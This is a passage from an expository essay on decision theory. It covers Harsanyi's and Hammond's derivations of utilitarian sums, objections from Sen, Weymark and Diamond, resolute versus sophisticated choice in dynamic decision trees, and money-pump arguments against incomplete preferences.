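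The third premise, individual welfarism, is about decision trees in which the agent's decisions affect only one person. Hammond assumes that there is a norm for these cases, that it satisfies the axioms, that society should follow it, and that it doesn't depend on what happens to anyone else. Suppose that Ann can take a safe job or start a business that will make her either rich or poor. If Bob has a job like the safe one, an egalitarian might prefer that Ann take the safe job, so that they end up equal. If Bob is rich, the egalitarian might prefer that she start the business, because it gives her a chance to catch up. Hammond's premise requires the same choice for Ann in both cases.

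### How the sum arises

Hammond uses these premises to meet the conditions of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give a precise version. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do the preferences of a social observer. Suppose also that the observer respects unanimity: she is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and prefers one if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Then, if W is the observer's expected utility and U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' expected utilities, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that

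W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

Hammond has norms for individuals instead of preferences, so he has to prove that society is indifferent between lotteries that give each person the same expected welfare. Suppose two lotteries do this for Ann and Bob. Since the correlation between their outcomes doesn't matter, we can change one person's lottery at a time. We first replace Ann's part of the first lottery with her part of the second. This affects only Ann, and her norm accepts both options, so society's norm does too. We then do the same for Bob, which gives us the second lottery. Society must therefore be indifferent between the two.

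The fruit example shows why the result is a sum. The two prospects are equally good, so they have the same expected social welfare:

½w(apple, strawberry) + ½w(coconut, coconut) = ½w(apple, coconut) + ½w(coconut, strawberry).

If we set w(coconut, coconut) to 0 and double both sides, we get

w(apple, strawberry) = w(apple, coconut) + w(coconut, strawberry).

On the right, the first term depends only on what Ann gets and the second only on what Bob gets. By individual welfarism, the first must be a positive multiple of Ann's welfare and the second a positive multiple of Bob's. Suppose that a banana, their favourite fruit, gives each person a welfare of 1 and a coconut gives each 0. An apple gives Ann 0.6, a strawberry gives Bob 0.8, and each person's welfare has a weight of 0.5. Giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry then has a social value of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is as good as a 70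 per cent chance that both get bananas and a 30 per cent chance that both get coconuts.

We can also remove the weights by redefining each person's welfare as their original welfare multiplied by their weight. The resulting simple sum looks more impartial than it is. If Ann's weight were 0.9 and Bob's 0.1, we could rescale in the same way, but Ann's fruit would still matter far more than Bob's. Impartiality requires another premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. It implies that we can use the same utility function for everyone.

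### What "welfare" means here

In Hammond's result, a person's welfare is whatever we should maximize the expected value of when our decisions affect only that person. It need not involve happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. Suppose a guardian is making decisions for an elderly man. On one view, the guardian should give him as pleasant a life as possible, and on another, as pious a life as possible, even if he hates it. Both views satisfy Hammond's premises if we apply them to everyone, and they lead to a sum of pleasure and a sum of piety. Both sums have the form of classical utilitarianism, but only the sum of pleasure has its content. Hammond describes this form as an empty shell that we have to fill with judgements about what counts as an ethically relevant consequence.

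Comparisons between people also become ethical judgements. If a healthy life has welfare 2 and a sick life has welfare 1, creating one healthy person is better than creating one sick person and equally as good as creating two. Hammond says this doesn't imply disregard for people who are sick, because the difference between the two numbers is also the gain from curing them. In the interview with Mongin, he compares a rich person who spends a few more euros on better wine with a poor mother who spends the same amount on medicine that could save her child's life. He says the money is worth more to the mother, and that this is partly a value judgement.

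The premises still have some moral content, because they connect risks within one life to inequality between lives. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Then 5 units for certain is better for Ann than an even chance of 10 or nothing, since the expected utilities are 2.24 and 1.58. Giving Ann and Bob 5 units each is also better than giving one of them 10 and the other nothing, since the total utilities are 4.47 and 3.16. This is a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If utility is instead proportional to wellbeing, we should be indifferent in both cases. The premises rule out being neutral about risks to Ann's wellbeing while caring about how wellbeing is distributed between her and Bob.

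### People who never exist

Hammond extends the sum to decisions that affect who will be born by treating non-existence as a characteristic that a potential person can have. He assumes that any decision is acceptable on behalf of someone who will never exist whatever we do. A potential person's welfare must then be constant across all outcomes in which they don't exist. He subtracts this constant from their welfare function, so that non-existence has welfare 0 and only people who exist count towards the sum.

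This zero is the level of welfare at which it becomes desirable, for a person's own sake, that they exist. It can be higher than the level at which someone is glad to be alive. Hammond uses this against Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that classical utilitarianism prefers an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with very good lives. Suppose we can have a billion people with a wellbeing of 100 or 200 billion people with a wellbeing of 1. The second population has twice the total wellbeing. But if a person's welfare is their wellbeing minus 20, the first population has a total welfare of 80 billion and the second has minus 3,800 billion.

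A high threshold has its own problems. If the threshold is 20, a person with a wellbeing of 1 is glad to be alive but has a welfare of minus 19, while a person in misery, with a wellbeing of minus 100, has a welfare of minus 120. Seven people with a wellbeing of 1 have a total welfare of minus 133, so it would be better to create the one miserable person than seven people who are glad to be alive.

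Harsanyi wanted to maximize average utility instead. Hammond told Mongin that this makes preferences change over time unless we keep track of everyone who has ever lived. Suppose ten people with a welfare of 2 each will be followed by ten people with 8 each, and the second group will then decide whether to create another ten people with 6 each. If we count all three groups, the extra people raise the average from 5 to 5.33, so the first group would plan to create them. Once the first group has died and is no longer counted, the extra people lower the average from 8 to 7, so the second group would not create them. If we maximize total welfare, the first group contributes the same amount whether or not the extra people are created, so counting the first group does not affect the decision.

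### Fairness and rights

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 because it leaves no room for fair procedures. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. If giving it to either patient is equally good, the formula implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first. Many people think tossing a coin is better, because it gives both patients a chance. Independence rules this view out, because it requires a mixture of two equally good outcomes to be as good as either of them. Individualistic consequentialism alone would allow the view, because the coin changes each patient's lottery.

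Hammond replies to Mongin that we can get more equality by using a more risk-averse welfare function. If this isn't enough, we can count fairness as one of the consequences that affect people's welfare. He treats rights the same way. In his view, rights matter only if they benefit the people who have them, and if they do, a good measure of welfare should already include them.

This answer is hard to combine with the derivation of the sum. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Harsanyi's proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for one person with any outcome for another. They defend this by arguing that ethical theory can consider cases that are merely logically possible. But if Ann's consequence can include having less than Bob, and Bob's can include having less than Ann, the assumption requires a profile in which each has less than the other. This is logically impossible, so the proof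 needs a different justification if personal consequences include such comparisons.

### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi's theorem isn't about utilitarianism, because the utilities in it only describe people's choices between lotteries. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up wellbeing, and the theorem doesn't show that these utilities measure it. In the square-root example, the sum of utilities is higher when two people have 5 units of wellbeing each than when one has 10 and the other has nothing, but the sum of wellbeing is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) trace this objection and one other in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*.

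The second objection comes from the economist John Weymark. The axioms of expected utility theory only concern how a person ranks lotteries, and many different sets of numbers represent the same ranking. If Ann's expected utility is U, then V = 2ᵁ represents her preferences just as well. Suppose that Ann's utility is 1 and Bob's is 3, which makes their V values 2 and 8. Adding the U values gives 4, and multiplying the V values gives 16, or 2⁴. Adding U values always ranks outcomes in the same way as multiplying V values, so the use of a sum seems to result from our choice of numbers. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers attempts to answer the objection with formal theories of measurement.

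Fleurbaey and Mongin answer both objections by starting with a classical utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by total happiness. They assume that we can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies expected utility theory and respects unanimity. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking is also a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. The two sums must rank riskless outcomes in the same way. If people's happiness can vary independently enough, each person's utility must therefore be proportional to their happiness, apart from a constant. Any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of happiness.

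The argument depends on whether such an extension exists. Suppose Ann and Bob each maximize the expected square root of their own happiness. They can each have 4 units for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Both prefer the certain 4, since its square root is 2 and the coin toss has an expected value of 1.58. But the coin toss produces a total of 10 whichever way it lands, and the alternative produces 8, so a classical utilitarian who satisfies expected utility theory must prefer the coin toss. She can't respect their unanimous preference, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Sen could say that this is the kind of case he was worried about.

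Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions whether "wellbeing" ever referred to a precise quantity that utilities could differ from. A box with sides twice as long as another's has four times the surface area and eight times the volume, so whether it is "twice the size" depends on what we measure. She tentatively concludes that "wellbeing" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. If so, Harsanyi could choose expected utility as the measure without misrepresenting the earlier utilitarians. But there are other candidates, such as counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. If Bentham clearly meant one of these, Sen's objection stands. Mongin and Pivato add that some critics wrongly infer that expected utility doesn't measure wellbeing from the claim that it might not.

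Hammond thinks Harsanyi's mistake was to start with individual utility functions instead of deriving them from ethical decisions. He proposes to set the weights on people's utilities by considering choices that vary the probability of becoming each person in society. Mongin replied that this doesn't explain why we should use expected utilities. Hammond answered that, because the decisions involve risk, we should use a single utility function for all possible lives, including no life at all. This function measures how good a life is for the purpose of making ethical decisions under risk, so Hammond doesn't need it to match an earlier concept of wellbeing. But someone who wants to justify maximizing total happiness must still show that we should measure the value of a life by its happiness.

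## Why plans already made and risks already run might count

Hammond's derivations of transitivity and independence both rely on consistency in subtrees. An agent who rejects that condition can therefore keep the consequentialist axiom and still depart from expected utility theory. Machina defended this position in 1989, and the philosopher Edward McClennen did so a year later. Both thought a rational agent may let the past, including things that could have happened but didn't, affect what she does next. Hammond disagreed, but in 1992 he named them among the few critics who had understood his theory.

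### The same choice in two trees

The best-known version of Allais's example has much larger prizes than $2,400 and $2,500. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, turns it into a decision tree, using a story from the decision analyst Howard Raiffa. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8:55 a woman says what she will do if she draws a white ball, and at 9:00 she draws. If the ball is white, at 9:05 she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. If it is orange, she has no choice to make, and she gets $1 million in one version, the rich tree, and nothing in the other, the poor tree.

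Each plan produces one lottery over the whole tree:

| | Take the million if white | Take the gamble if white |
|---|---|---|
| Rich tree | $1 million for certain | 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million, 1% nothing |
| Poor tree | 11% $1 million, 89% nothing | 10% $5 million, 90% nothing |

When people choose directly between the lotteries in each row, the most common pattern is to take the certain $1 million in the first and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second. Suppose the woman has these preferences.

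The subtree that starts at 9:05 has the same options, probabilities and prizes in both trees. Raiffa asked whether her choice after a white ball should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether what she announces at 8:55 should differ from what she does at 9:05. It seems natural to answer no to both, but nobody with Allais's preferences can. As with the smaller prizes, if she makes the same choice at 9:05 in both trees, then in one of them she departs from what she wanted at 8:55.

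### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Suppose that the woman would take the million if her problem began at 9:05. She then has no trouble in the rich tree, because she plans to take the million and does. In the poor tree, what she does depends on how she treats her own plans. To show this, we can let her leave the poor tree at 8:50 in exchange for a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $4.9 million. She ranks this ticket a little below a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and well above an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

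A naive agent follows whatever plan looks best at each moment, without asking whether she will carry it out. She refuses the ticket because she intends to gamble. If she draws a white ball, she changes her mind and takes the million. She ends up with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, the lottery she ranked last.

A sophisticated agent predicts what she will do at 9:05 and ignores any plan she won't carry out. She knows she would take the million, so she compares the ticket with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and accepts the ticket. She would also pay to bind herself to the gamble if she could.

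A resolute agent refuses the ticket and plans to gamble. If she draws a white ball, she gambles because that was her plan. She gets a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, the option all three women ranked first at 8:50. Lotito compares the same three types of agent using Hammond's example of a man who is curious about a drug. A naive man becomes an addict, a sophisticated man never tries the drug, and a resolute man takes one dose and stops.

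The resolute woman breaks consistency in subtrees, because at 9:05 she takes the million in the rich tree and gambles in the poor one. But she satisfies the consequentialist axiom, because in each tree she ends up with the lottery she would have picked from a list of the same two.

The naive and sophisticated women satisfy consistency in subtrees, since both take the million at 9:05 whichever tree they are in, but they break the consequentialist axiom. Offered the two poor-tree lotteries on a list, they would pick the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, but in the tree itself, without the ticket, they get the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Sarin and Wakker point out in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* that the axiom combines two requirements, and each woman fails a different one. An agent must carry out the plan she chose at the start, which the naive woman fails to do, and the shape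 of the tree must make no difference to her, which it does for the sophisticated woman. None of the three has to reject unrestricted domain, because each has a rule that covers every finite tree.

### Machina on risks already run

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) mainly objects that Hammond's kind of argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. An agent's preferences are separable if the value of what happens on one branch doesn't depend on what would have happened on the others. Independence requires this kind of separability. The woman's preferences aren't separable, because she would swap the million on the white balls for the gamble when the orange balls pay nothing, but not when they pay $1 million.

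If we cut the tree at 9:05 and treat the rest as a new problem, we assume that the orange balls no longer matter. This assumption is harmless for someone with separable preferences, but the woman rejects it, and that is why she has Allais's preferences. So when a critic shows that she would contradict herself if she ignored the orange balls, she can reply that she has no reason to ignore them.

Machina's alternative is to keep the whole lottery in view. Suppose a function V scores complete lotteries. At 9:05 in the rich tree, with a white ball in her hand, the woman compares

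V(89% $1 million, 11% $1 million) and V(89% $1 million, 10% $5 million, 1% nothing).

She has already run the 89 per cent risk, but she still enters it in the formula. This gives her the same two lotteries she compared at 8:55, so she gets the same answer and takes the million. In the poor tree the 89 per cent is a chance of nothing, and she gambles. Her actions therefore match her plans in every tree. Machina says the earlier risk is gone in the sense that she has "consumed" it, "rather than gone in the sense of irrelevant". Similarly, someone who had curry for lunch takes that into account when choosing dinner.

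One weakness of this comparison is that the lunch happened, so it can still affect how much someone enjoys dinner. The woman never drew an orange ball, and it is harder to say how having had a chance of drawing one affects her now.

The charge of circularity is also only partly right. The sophisticated woman accepts consistency in subtrees and still has Allais's preferences, so the condition doesn't imply independence without the consequentialist axiom. Machina accepts that axiom, and anyone who does must accept independence if they accept consistency in subtrees. His objection shows that he has no reason to accept the condition, but not that it is false.

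His proposal has practical drawbacks. Sarin and Wakker observe that it rules out working backwards through a decision tree, because the best choice at a node now depends on what lies on other branches. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die and faces a different yes-or-no choice after each result. Working backwards, she makes ten separate comparisons, but if she has to compare complete plans, she has 1,024 to consider.

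It is also unclear how far back an agent should count past risks. Suppose the woman won her place at the urn in a raffle that half the entrants won. Before the raffle, her chance of $5 million was 5 per cent and her chance of $1 million was 5.5 per cent. If she must count the orange balls, it's not obvious why she shouldn't count the raffle, or every other risk she has ever run. An agent who satisfies consistency in subtrees doesn't face this question.

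### The mother who tosses a coin

Machina's most persuasive case involves a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Diamond had used the same preference against Harsanyi.

Suppose that she tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son argues that she should toss again, since she still has one treat, two children and a coin, and she prefers tossing to giving the treat to his sister. Hammond's condition of consistency in subtrees requires her to do so, because a mother who faced these options without having already tossed would toss. But most people would say that she need not toss again, because the boy has had his chance.

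In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a second toss would be unfair. The boy had a 1/2 chance of winning the first toss. If his mother tosses again when he loses the first, he has another 1/4 chance of losing the first and winning the second, so his total chance is 3/4 and his sister's is 1/4. If the mother offered both children another toss whenever they lost, no toss would ever settle who gets the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen's explanation that the treat belongs to the sister once she has won, and her brother no longer has a claim to it.

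Both explanations refer to something that has already happened. What the mother should do depends on whether she has tossed the coin, even though her options are the same either way. The coin toss gives Machina a clearer case than the urn does. It can matter that the mother gave the boy his half chance, whereas nobody owes the woman at the urn anything because of the orange balls.

The mother's preference also gives her a reason to avoid free information, which decision theorists often regard as irrational. Thoma lists this avoidance among the standard complaints against people who violate independence. But a mother who wants to be fair has to decide which child gets heads before she sees how the coin has landed. If she looks first, she is just choosing a child. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore think that critics beg the question if they treat her refusal to look as evidence that her preference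 is irrational.

### McClennen on keeping to a plan

McClennen, in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), divided Hammond's argument into smaller principles to see which of them an agent could do without. Thoma gives the main three, which we can apply to the woman at the urn:

- Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence: she makes the same choice whether she acts for herself at 9:05 or gives a lawyer binding instructions at 8:55.
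- Dynamic consistency: she doesn't plan to do anything that she can foresee she won't do.
- Separability: at 9:05 she chooses as she would if the problem were new.

McClennen proved that these principles, with some technical assumptions, imply expected utility theory. The sophisticated woman rejects the principle about the lawyer. In the poor tree she would tell the lawyer to gamble, but she would take the million if she were there herself. McClennen rejects separability, which Hammond calls consistency in subtrees. He says the resolute agent treats her evaluation at the start as "dispositive" of her later evaluation.

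The woman can look at her choice at 9:05 in three ways. She can consider the options still open to her, the remaining parts of the plans she compared at 8:55, or a new problem with the same options. Hammond thinks her verdict on the open options must match her verdict on the new problem. McClennen thinks it must match her verdict on the plans. If an agent's preferences are separable, these two standards always agree.

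Critics object that this makes resolute choice either irrational or mysterious. If the resolute woman has drawn a white ball in the poor tree and would now rather have the million, she gambles against her own preference and risks getting nothing. If she would now rather gamble, we need to know why, since she would take the million if she had walked in at 9:05. She can't just point to her plan, because her reason for making it has gone. She planned to gamble because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million looked better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and neither lottery is on offer any more.

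Machina's agent takes the second side of this dilemma and prefers to gamble at 9:05, because she still counts the risk she has run. Lotito regards Machina's and McClennen's theories as substantially equivalent because their agents make the same choices, but she describes McClennen's agent as carrying out a choice that he "disprefers". McClennen therefore needs a different answer to critics.

McClennen answers pragmatically, by asking whether an agent loses anything by violating a principle. In the poor tree, the agents who respect separability are the ones who lose. They can get their favourite lottery only if someone else enforces their plan, whereas the resolute woman gets it without help. If a rule of choice predictably gives her something she ranks lower, she has a reason to adopt another rule, and it would be odd to call her irrational for doing so.

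This is convincing if we judge the woman by her ranking at 8:50. Once she holds a white ball, she could take a certain million, and gambling is worse by the ranking she applies to new problems. The pragmatic test doesn't settle which ranking to use. McClennen can say that the earlier one takes account of all 100 balls, and a critic can reply that she already knows the ball is white and that a rational agent uses what she knows. The same disagreement arises over the man with the drug. Many people would say that we admire him for stopping after one dose because his craving isn't a good guide to what he should want. The woman has no craving at 9:05, but she does have better information.

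### Hammond's reply

Hammond would treat the woman's resolution like the patient's promise, as part of the consequences. If the woman cares about keeping her resolutions, one end point of the poor tree is "a million dollars and a broken resolution". The rich tree has no such end point, because there she resolved to take the million. The two subtrees are then different problems, and she can choose differently in them without violating consistency.

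This describes someone who values keeping her word to herself. It doesn't fit McClennen's agent so well, because she may care about resolutions only as a way to get the lottery she wants. She would be just as happy if a lawyer enforced the plan. A theory that credits her with a taste for resolutions gets her motive wrong, even if it predicts what she does.

Redescribing the consequences works better in some cases than in others. It works in an example that Thoma takes from Machina. Someone has a 99 per cent chance of winning a trip to Venice, and can choose whether to watch a film about Venice or be bored at home if she doesn't win. She would normally prefer the film, but here she prefers boredom, because the film would remind her of what she had missed. Her preferences violate independence if the film counts as the same consequence in both cases, but not if we list the film with disappointment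 as a separate consequence.

In Allais's example, the woman may instead value the fact that the million in the rich tree is certain, regardless of how she feels about that certainty. No single end point has this property, since a million dollars is certain only if every other end point also pays a million. We could write "a million dollars that was certain" at each end point, but then each would contain a description of the whole tree. If Hammond allowed such consequences, his theory would no longer rule out Allais's preferences.

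### Recent defences

Lara Buchak, who defends an alternative to expected utility theory, argued in 2013 that people with preferences like Allais's can reject either separability or the principle about the lawyer, and that at least one of these responses works. Bradley and Stefánsson, writing a decade later, think the right response depends on why someone has the preferences.

On one view, a chance of a good can be valuable in itself, and a half chance can be worth more than half as much as the good. Suppose a half chance of a treat is worth 0.7 of a treat. If a mother tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat, their chances before the toss are worth 1.4 treats in total, while giving the treat to one of them is worth 1. This explains why she prefers to toss.

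Now suppose there are three children. The mother can give the treat to Ruth, or toss a coin between Ben and Gail and give the winner the treat minus one small bite. If the bite is small enough, she prefers to toss. The coin lands in Ben's favour. If she now considers only the treat, she should give all of it to Ruth rather than a slightly smaller one to Ben. A naive mother would toss the coin and then give the treat to Ruth. A sophisticated mother who expected this would give it to Ruth straight away.

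Bradley and Stefánsson think that she should do neither. In their view, the toss benefited both Ben and Gail, even though Gail lost, because it gave each of them a half chance of getting the treat. Giving the treat to Ruth would take this benefit back, because neither Ben nor Gail ever had a chance if the mother was always going to give it to Ruth. So she has good reason to give Ben the treat when the time comes, she can predict that she will, and she can therefore choose the toss. She is both sophisticated and resolute, a combination that Włodek Rabinowicz defended in 1995 and again in 2020 and calls "wise choice".

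This answers the objection that resolute choice is unexplained, because the mother's reason for keeping to the plan still applies after the toss. The answer depends on whether Gail gained anything from having a chance at the treat, even though she didn't get it. Someone who thinks only the treat matters would say she gained nothing and the bite was wasted.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to the woman at the urn. People usually explain Allais's preferences by a wish to eliminate risk, or to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing after passing up a sure million. Both motives still apply at 9:05 in the poor tree, where she can eliminate all risk by taking the million, even though she might have drawn an orange ball earlier. They conclude that she should plan to take the million in both trees, and then take it. She can still prefer the 10 per cent chance of $5 million when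 she chooses from a list, because then neither option is certain. On this view she doesn't need to bind herself, since she would rather choose at 9:05, when a certain million is available, than at 8:55, when it isn't. Like a sophisticated agent, she keeps consistency in subtrees and breaks the consequentialist axiom, but she has a reason to treat the tree and the list as different problems.

They reach a similar conclusion about Ellsberg's urn. Before the draw, the chance of red is known to be 1/3. Once someone learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red could be anywhere from 1/3, if there are no yellow balls, to 1, if there are no black ones. The chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Someone who preferred red because its chance was known no longer has that reason, and it would be strange to keep the bet just because they had planned to. Hill had already argued that a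 person who expects to learn something before choosing is in a different position from one who doesn't, so the two problems needn't have the same answer.

An agent who breaks the consequentialist axiom in this way has to be careful about which features of a tree she allows to matter. Sarin and Wakker imagine an ice-cream vendor whose profits depend on the weather and the size of the crowd. An analyst can draw the tree with either the weather or the crowd first, and the vendor makes no decision between the two. Suppose the vendor works backwards, replacing each gamble with the sure amount he finds equally good. Sarin and Wakker prove that if he always gets the same answer for both trees, his preferences must satisfy independence. If he violates independence, the value of his stall can depend on the order in which the analyst draws the branches.

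Bradley and Stefánsson's reasons don't justify this, because the vendor never has more information when making a choice in one tree than in the other. He can avoid it by combining successive chance events into a single lottery and working backwards only through his own decisions. The order of chance events then matters to him only when he has a choice to make after one and before the next.

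## Choosing in trees without a complete ranking

Machina and McClennen both reject independence, but like most of Hammond's critics, they agree with him that agents can rank any two lotteries. In 1992 Hammond named only three notable exceptions, Isaac Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld and Truman Bewley, who reject ordering. Seidenfeld (1988) argued in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* that someone who has to give up either independence or ordering should keep independence and allow preferences to be incomplete.

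### Not comparable, and not equal either

Suppose a student has been offered a place to study medicine and a place to study music. She doesn't prefer either, but she doesn't think they are equally good. If the medical school adds a $500 grant, she prefers medicine with the grant to medicine without it, but she still can't rank it against music. If she thought medicine and music were equally good, the grant would make her prefer medicine.

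In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this relation a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference by its insensitivity to small changes. Without this feature, the distinction would make no practical difference. If we took someone who satisfies expected utility theory and relabelled all her ties as gaps, she would make the same choices and be no easier to exploit.

Levi's theory gives one account of how gaps arise. The student may have two standards for judging a career, security and vocation, and no fixed way of weighing them against each other:

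| | Medicine | Medicine with grant | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 10.1 | 5 |
| Vocation | 5 | 5.1 | 10 |

*Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives Levi's rule for such cases. An agent may have a set of probability functions and a set of utility functions, and an option is admissible if it maximizes expected utility for at least one pairing of a probability function with a utility function. When all three options are available to the student, medicine with the grant is admissible because it is best for security, and music is admissible because it is best for vocation. Medicine without the grant is inadmissible because it is best on neither standard. If the grant isn't available, medicine without it and music are both admissible.

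The rule also applies to unknown probabilities. In Ellsberg's urn, red is the better bet if there are few black balls and black is better if there are many, so both are admissible. The same is true of the second pair of bets, so someone who bets on red in the first pair and on black-or-yellow in the second follows the rule both times.

Comparing options two at a time can't always tell us which are admissible. Suppose the student could also study music therapy, which scores 7 on both standards. It is admissible against medicine alone, because it is better for vocation, and against music alone, because it is better for security. But if all three are available, it is inadmissible because it isn't best on either standard. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, therefore describe an agent by a choice function, which gives the admissible options for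 each menu, instead of by a ranking of pairs.

### Choosing a plan and choosing step by step

Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, discusses Hammond's argument using a tree with two stages. The agent first chooses A or B. If she chooses A, she then chooses between 1 and 2, and if she chooses B, she then chooses between 3 and 4. We can represent this as a single choice among four plans, called the normal form. But in the tree itself, the extensive form, she has only two options at the first stage. She can't choose 1 yet, because reaching it depends on what she chooses after A.

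For an agent with a complete and transitive ranking of the four results, this makes no difference. If 1 is the best of the four, it is still better than 2 when she has to choose between the two. But an agent with gaps in her ranking may accept an option at the second stage that she would have rejected from the full list.

Suppose the medical school will withdraw the student's grant unless she accepts its offer by Friday. If she accepts by then, she gets medicine with the grant (x+). If she waits, she can choose on Monday between medicine without the grant (x) and music (y). The feasible set is {x, x+, y}. The student is willing to choose any option that no other available option beats. From all three, she is therefore willing to choose x+ or y, but on Monday she would be willing to choose x or y.

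We can now ask what she might do on Friday:

| What she accepts on Friday | Where she may end up |
|---|---|
| Only the grant | x+ |
| Only waiting | x or y |
| Either | x+, x or y |

None of these matches her choices from the list. She satisfies consistency in subtrees, because on Monday she treats the choice as a new one, but she breaks the consequentialist axiom.

Changing her choice from the full list wouldn't satisfy all of Hammond's conditions either, as long as she treats the three pairs as we have described. If she accepted x from the list, she would break the axiom in a tree where she can have y now or choose later between x and x+, because she would never take x there. If she accepted only x+ or only y, she would break it in a tree where she can have x now or choose later between x+ and y, because she would accept either of them later.

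If the student waits on Friday and then chooses medicine on Monday, she ends up with x when she could have had x+. Gustafsson, who calls this kind of tree the Single-Souring Money Pump, thinks she should regret the first choice, when she turned down $500, rather than the second, when she turned down music, which she doesn't prefer to medicine.

He also argues that waiting is irrational even if she goes on to choose music, since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she does later. This is harder to accept if she is certain that she will choose music, because then waiting seems to do her no harm. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't depend on what she expects to do. Her certainty would matter only if it made choosing medicine on Monday irrational, and he thinks nothing that happened before Monday could do that.

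### Never settling for less than you turned down

The usual repair is to add a rule that you never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. If the student lets the grant lapse, she must choose music. She may still accept the grant on Friday, so she ends up with x+ or y, just as she would from the list. She now satisfies the consequentialist axiom in this tree.

But a student who was never offered a grant may choose either medicine or music on Monday. If T is the whole tree and n is Monday's choice node, the rule gives β(T, n) = {music}, whereas β(T(n), n) = {medicine, music}. The two students face the same subtree, but the rule permits them different choices, so it violates consistency in subtrees.

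The resolute woman at the urn also gives up this condition, but doing so is easier for the student. The resolute woman has to gamble when she might now prefer a million for certain. The student doesn't prefer medicine to music on Monday, so choosing music doesn't go against any of her preferences.

Gustafsson still objects that the grant is a sunk cost. By Monday she can't have it whatever she does, and he thinks only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her. He considers a reply based on forward induction, in which she assumes that her earlier choice was rational and works out what she must do now to make it so. On this reply, she should choose music, because turning down the grant was rational only if she was going to do that. But he doesn't see why the rationality of Friday's choice should matter to her on Monday.

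The comparison with sunk costs is not entirely fair to the student. People who finish a bad film because they paid for the ticket do something they would rather not do. She has to choose between two options she can't rank, and letting the past decide doesn't make her worse off by her current preferences. She has a practical reason to adopt such a rule in advance, because it prevents her from ending up with something worse than she could have had. But if only what lies ahead can give her a reason, she no longer has this one by Monday.

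She could instead be cautious. If she waits, she will get x or y. Neither is better than x+, and one of them is worse, so she accepts the grant on Friday. This keeps consistency in subtrees and avoids the loss. It still breaks the consequentialist axiom, because she would have accepted music from the list but never gets it in the tree.

Gustafsson shows that an exploiter can use this caution against her. Suppose she has a place to study medicine with a $1,000 grant, and differences of a few hundred dollars do not close her preferential gaps. Someone with influence at both schools makes her four offers, one after another. If she accepts one, the process ends. If she refuses all four, she keeps her original place and grant.

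1. She pays $100 and keeps her place in medicine.
2. She pays $200 and keeps her place in medicine.
3. She swaps it for a place in music with a $1,000 grant.
4. She swaps it for a place in music with a $900 grant.

She works backwards. At the fourth offer, she might either keep medicine with $1,000 or take music with $900. Neither is better than the third offer, music with $1,000, and music with $900 is worse, so she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between medicine with $800 and music with $1,000, and might take either. Neither is better than the first offer, medicine with $900, and medicine with $800 is worse, so she accepts the first offer. She ends up with medicine and $900, though she could have kept medicine and $1,000 by refusing every offer.

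A student who never settles for less than she turned down can avoid this if she knows she will follow her rule. If she refused music with $1,000, she wouldn't then take music with $900, so refusing the third offer would leave her with medicine and $1,000. Whether she accepts or refuses the third offer, she has no reason to pay $100 or $200 at the start. So the scheme works only if she ignores the offers she has already refused. It is an argument against incomplete preferences for people who accept consistency in subtrees.

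Another simple rule is to trade only for something you strictly prefer to what you already have. It protects the student from the loss in the first tree, because she would start with x+ and never swap it for the chance to choose later. But it can make her miss a gain. Suppose she has medicine without the grant, can swap it for music, and could then swap music for medicine with the grant. She refuses the first swap because she doesn't prefer music, so she is left with x when she could have had x+. A commenter on the online post *Why Not Subagents* makes this objection and says that the rule about options you have turned down avoids both problems.

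*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a proposal for AI agents, uses two standards that correspond to these cases. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the first tree, a student who will take any option as long as she doesn't prefer another available one is not opportunistic, but her preferences don't force her to lose the $500, because she could have chosen music on Monday.

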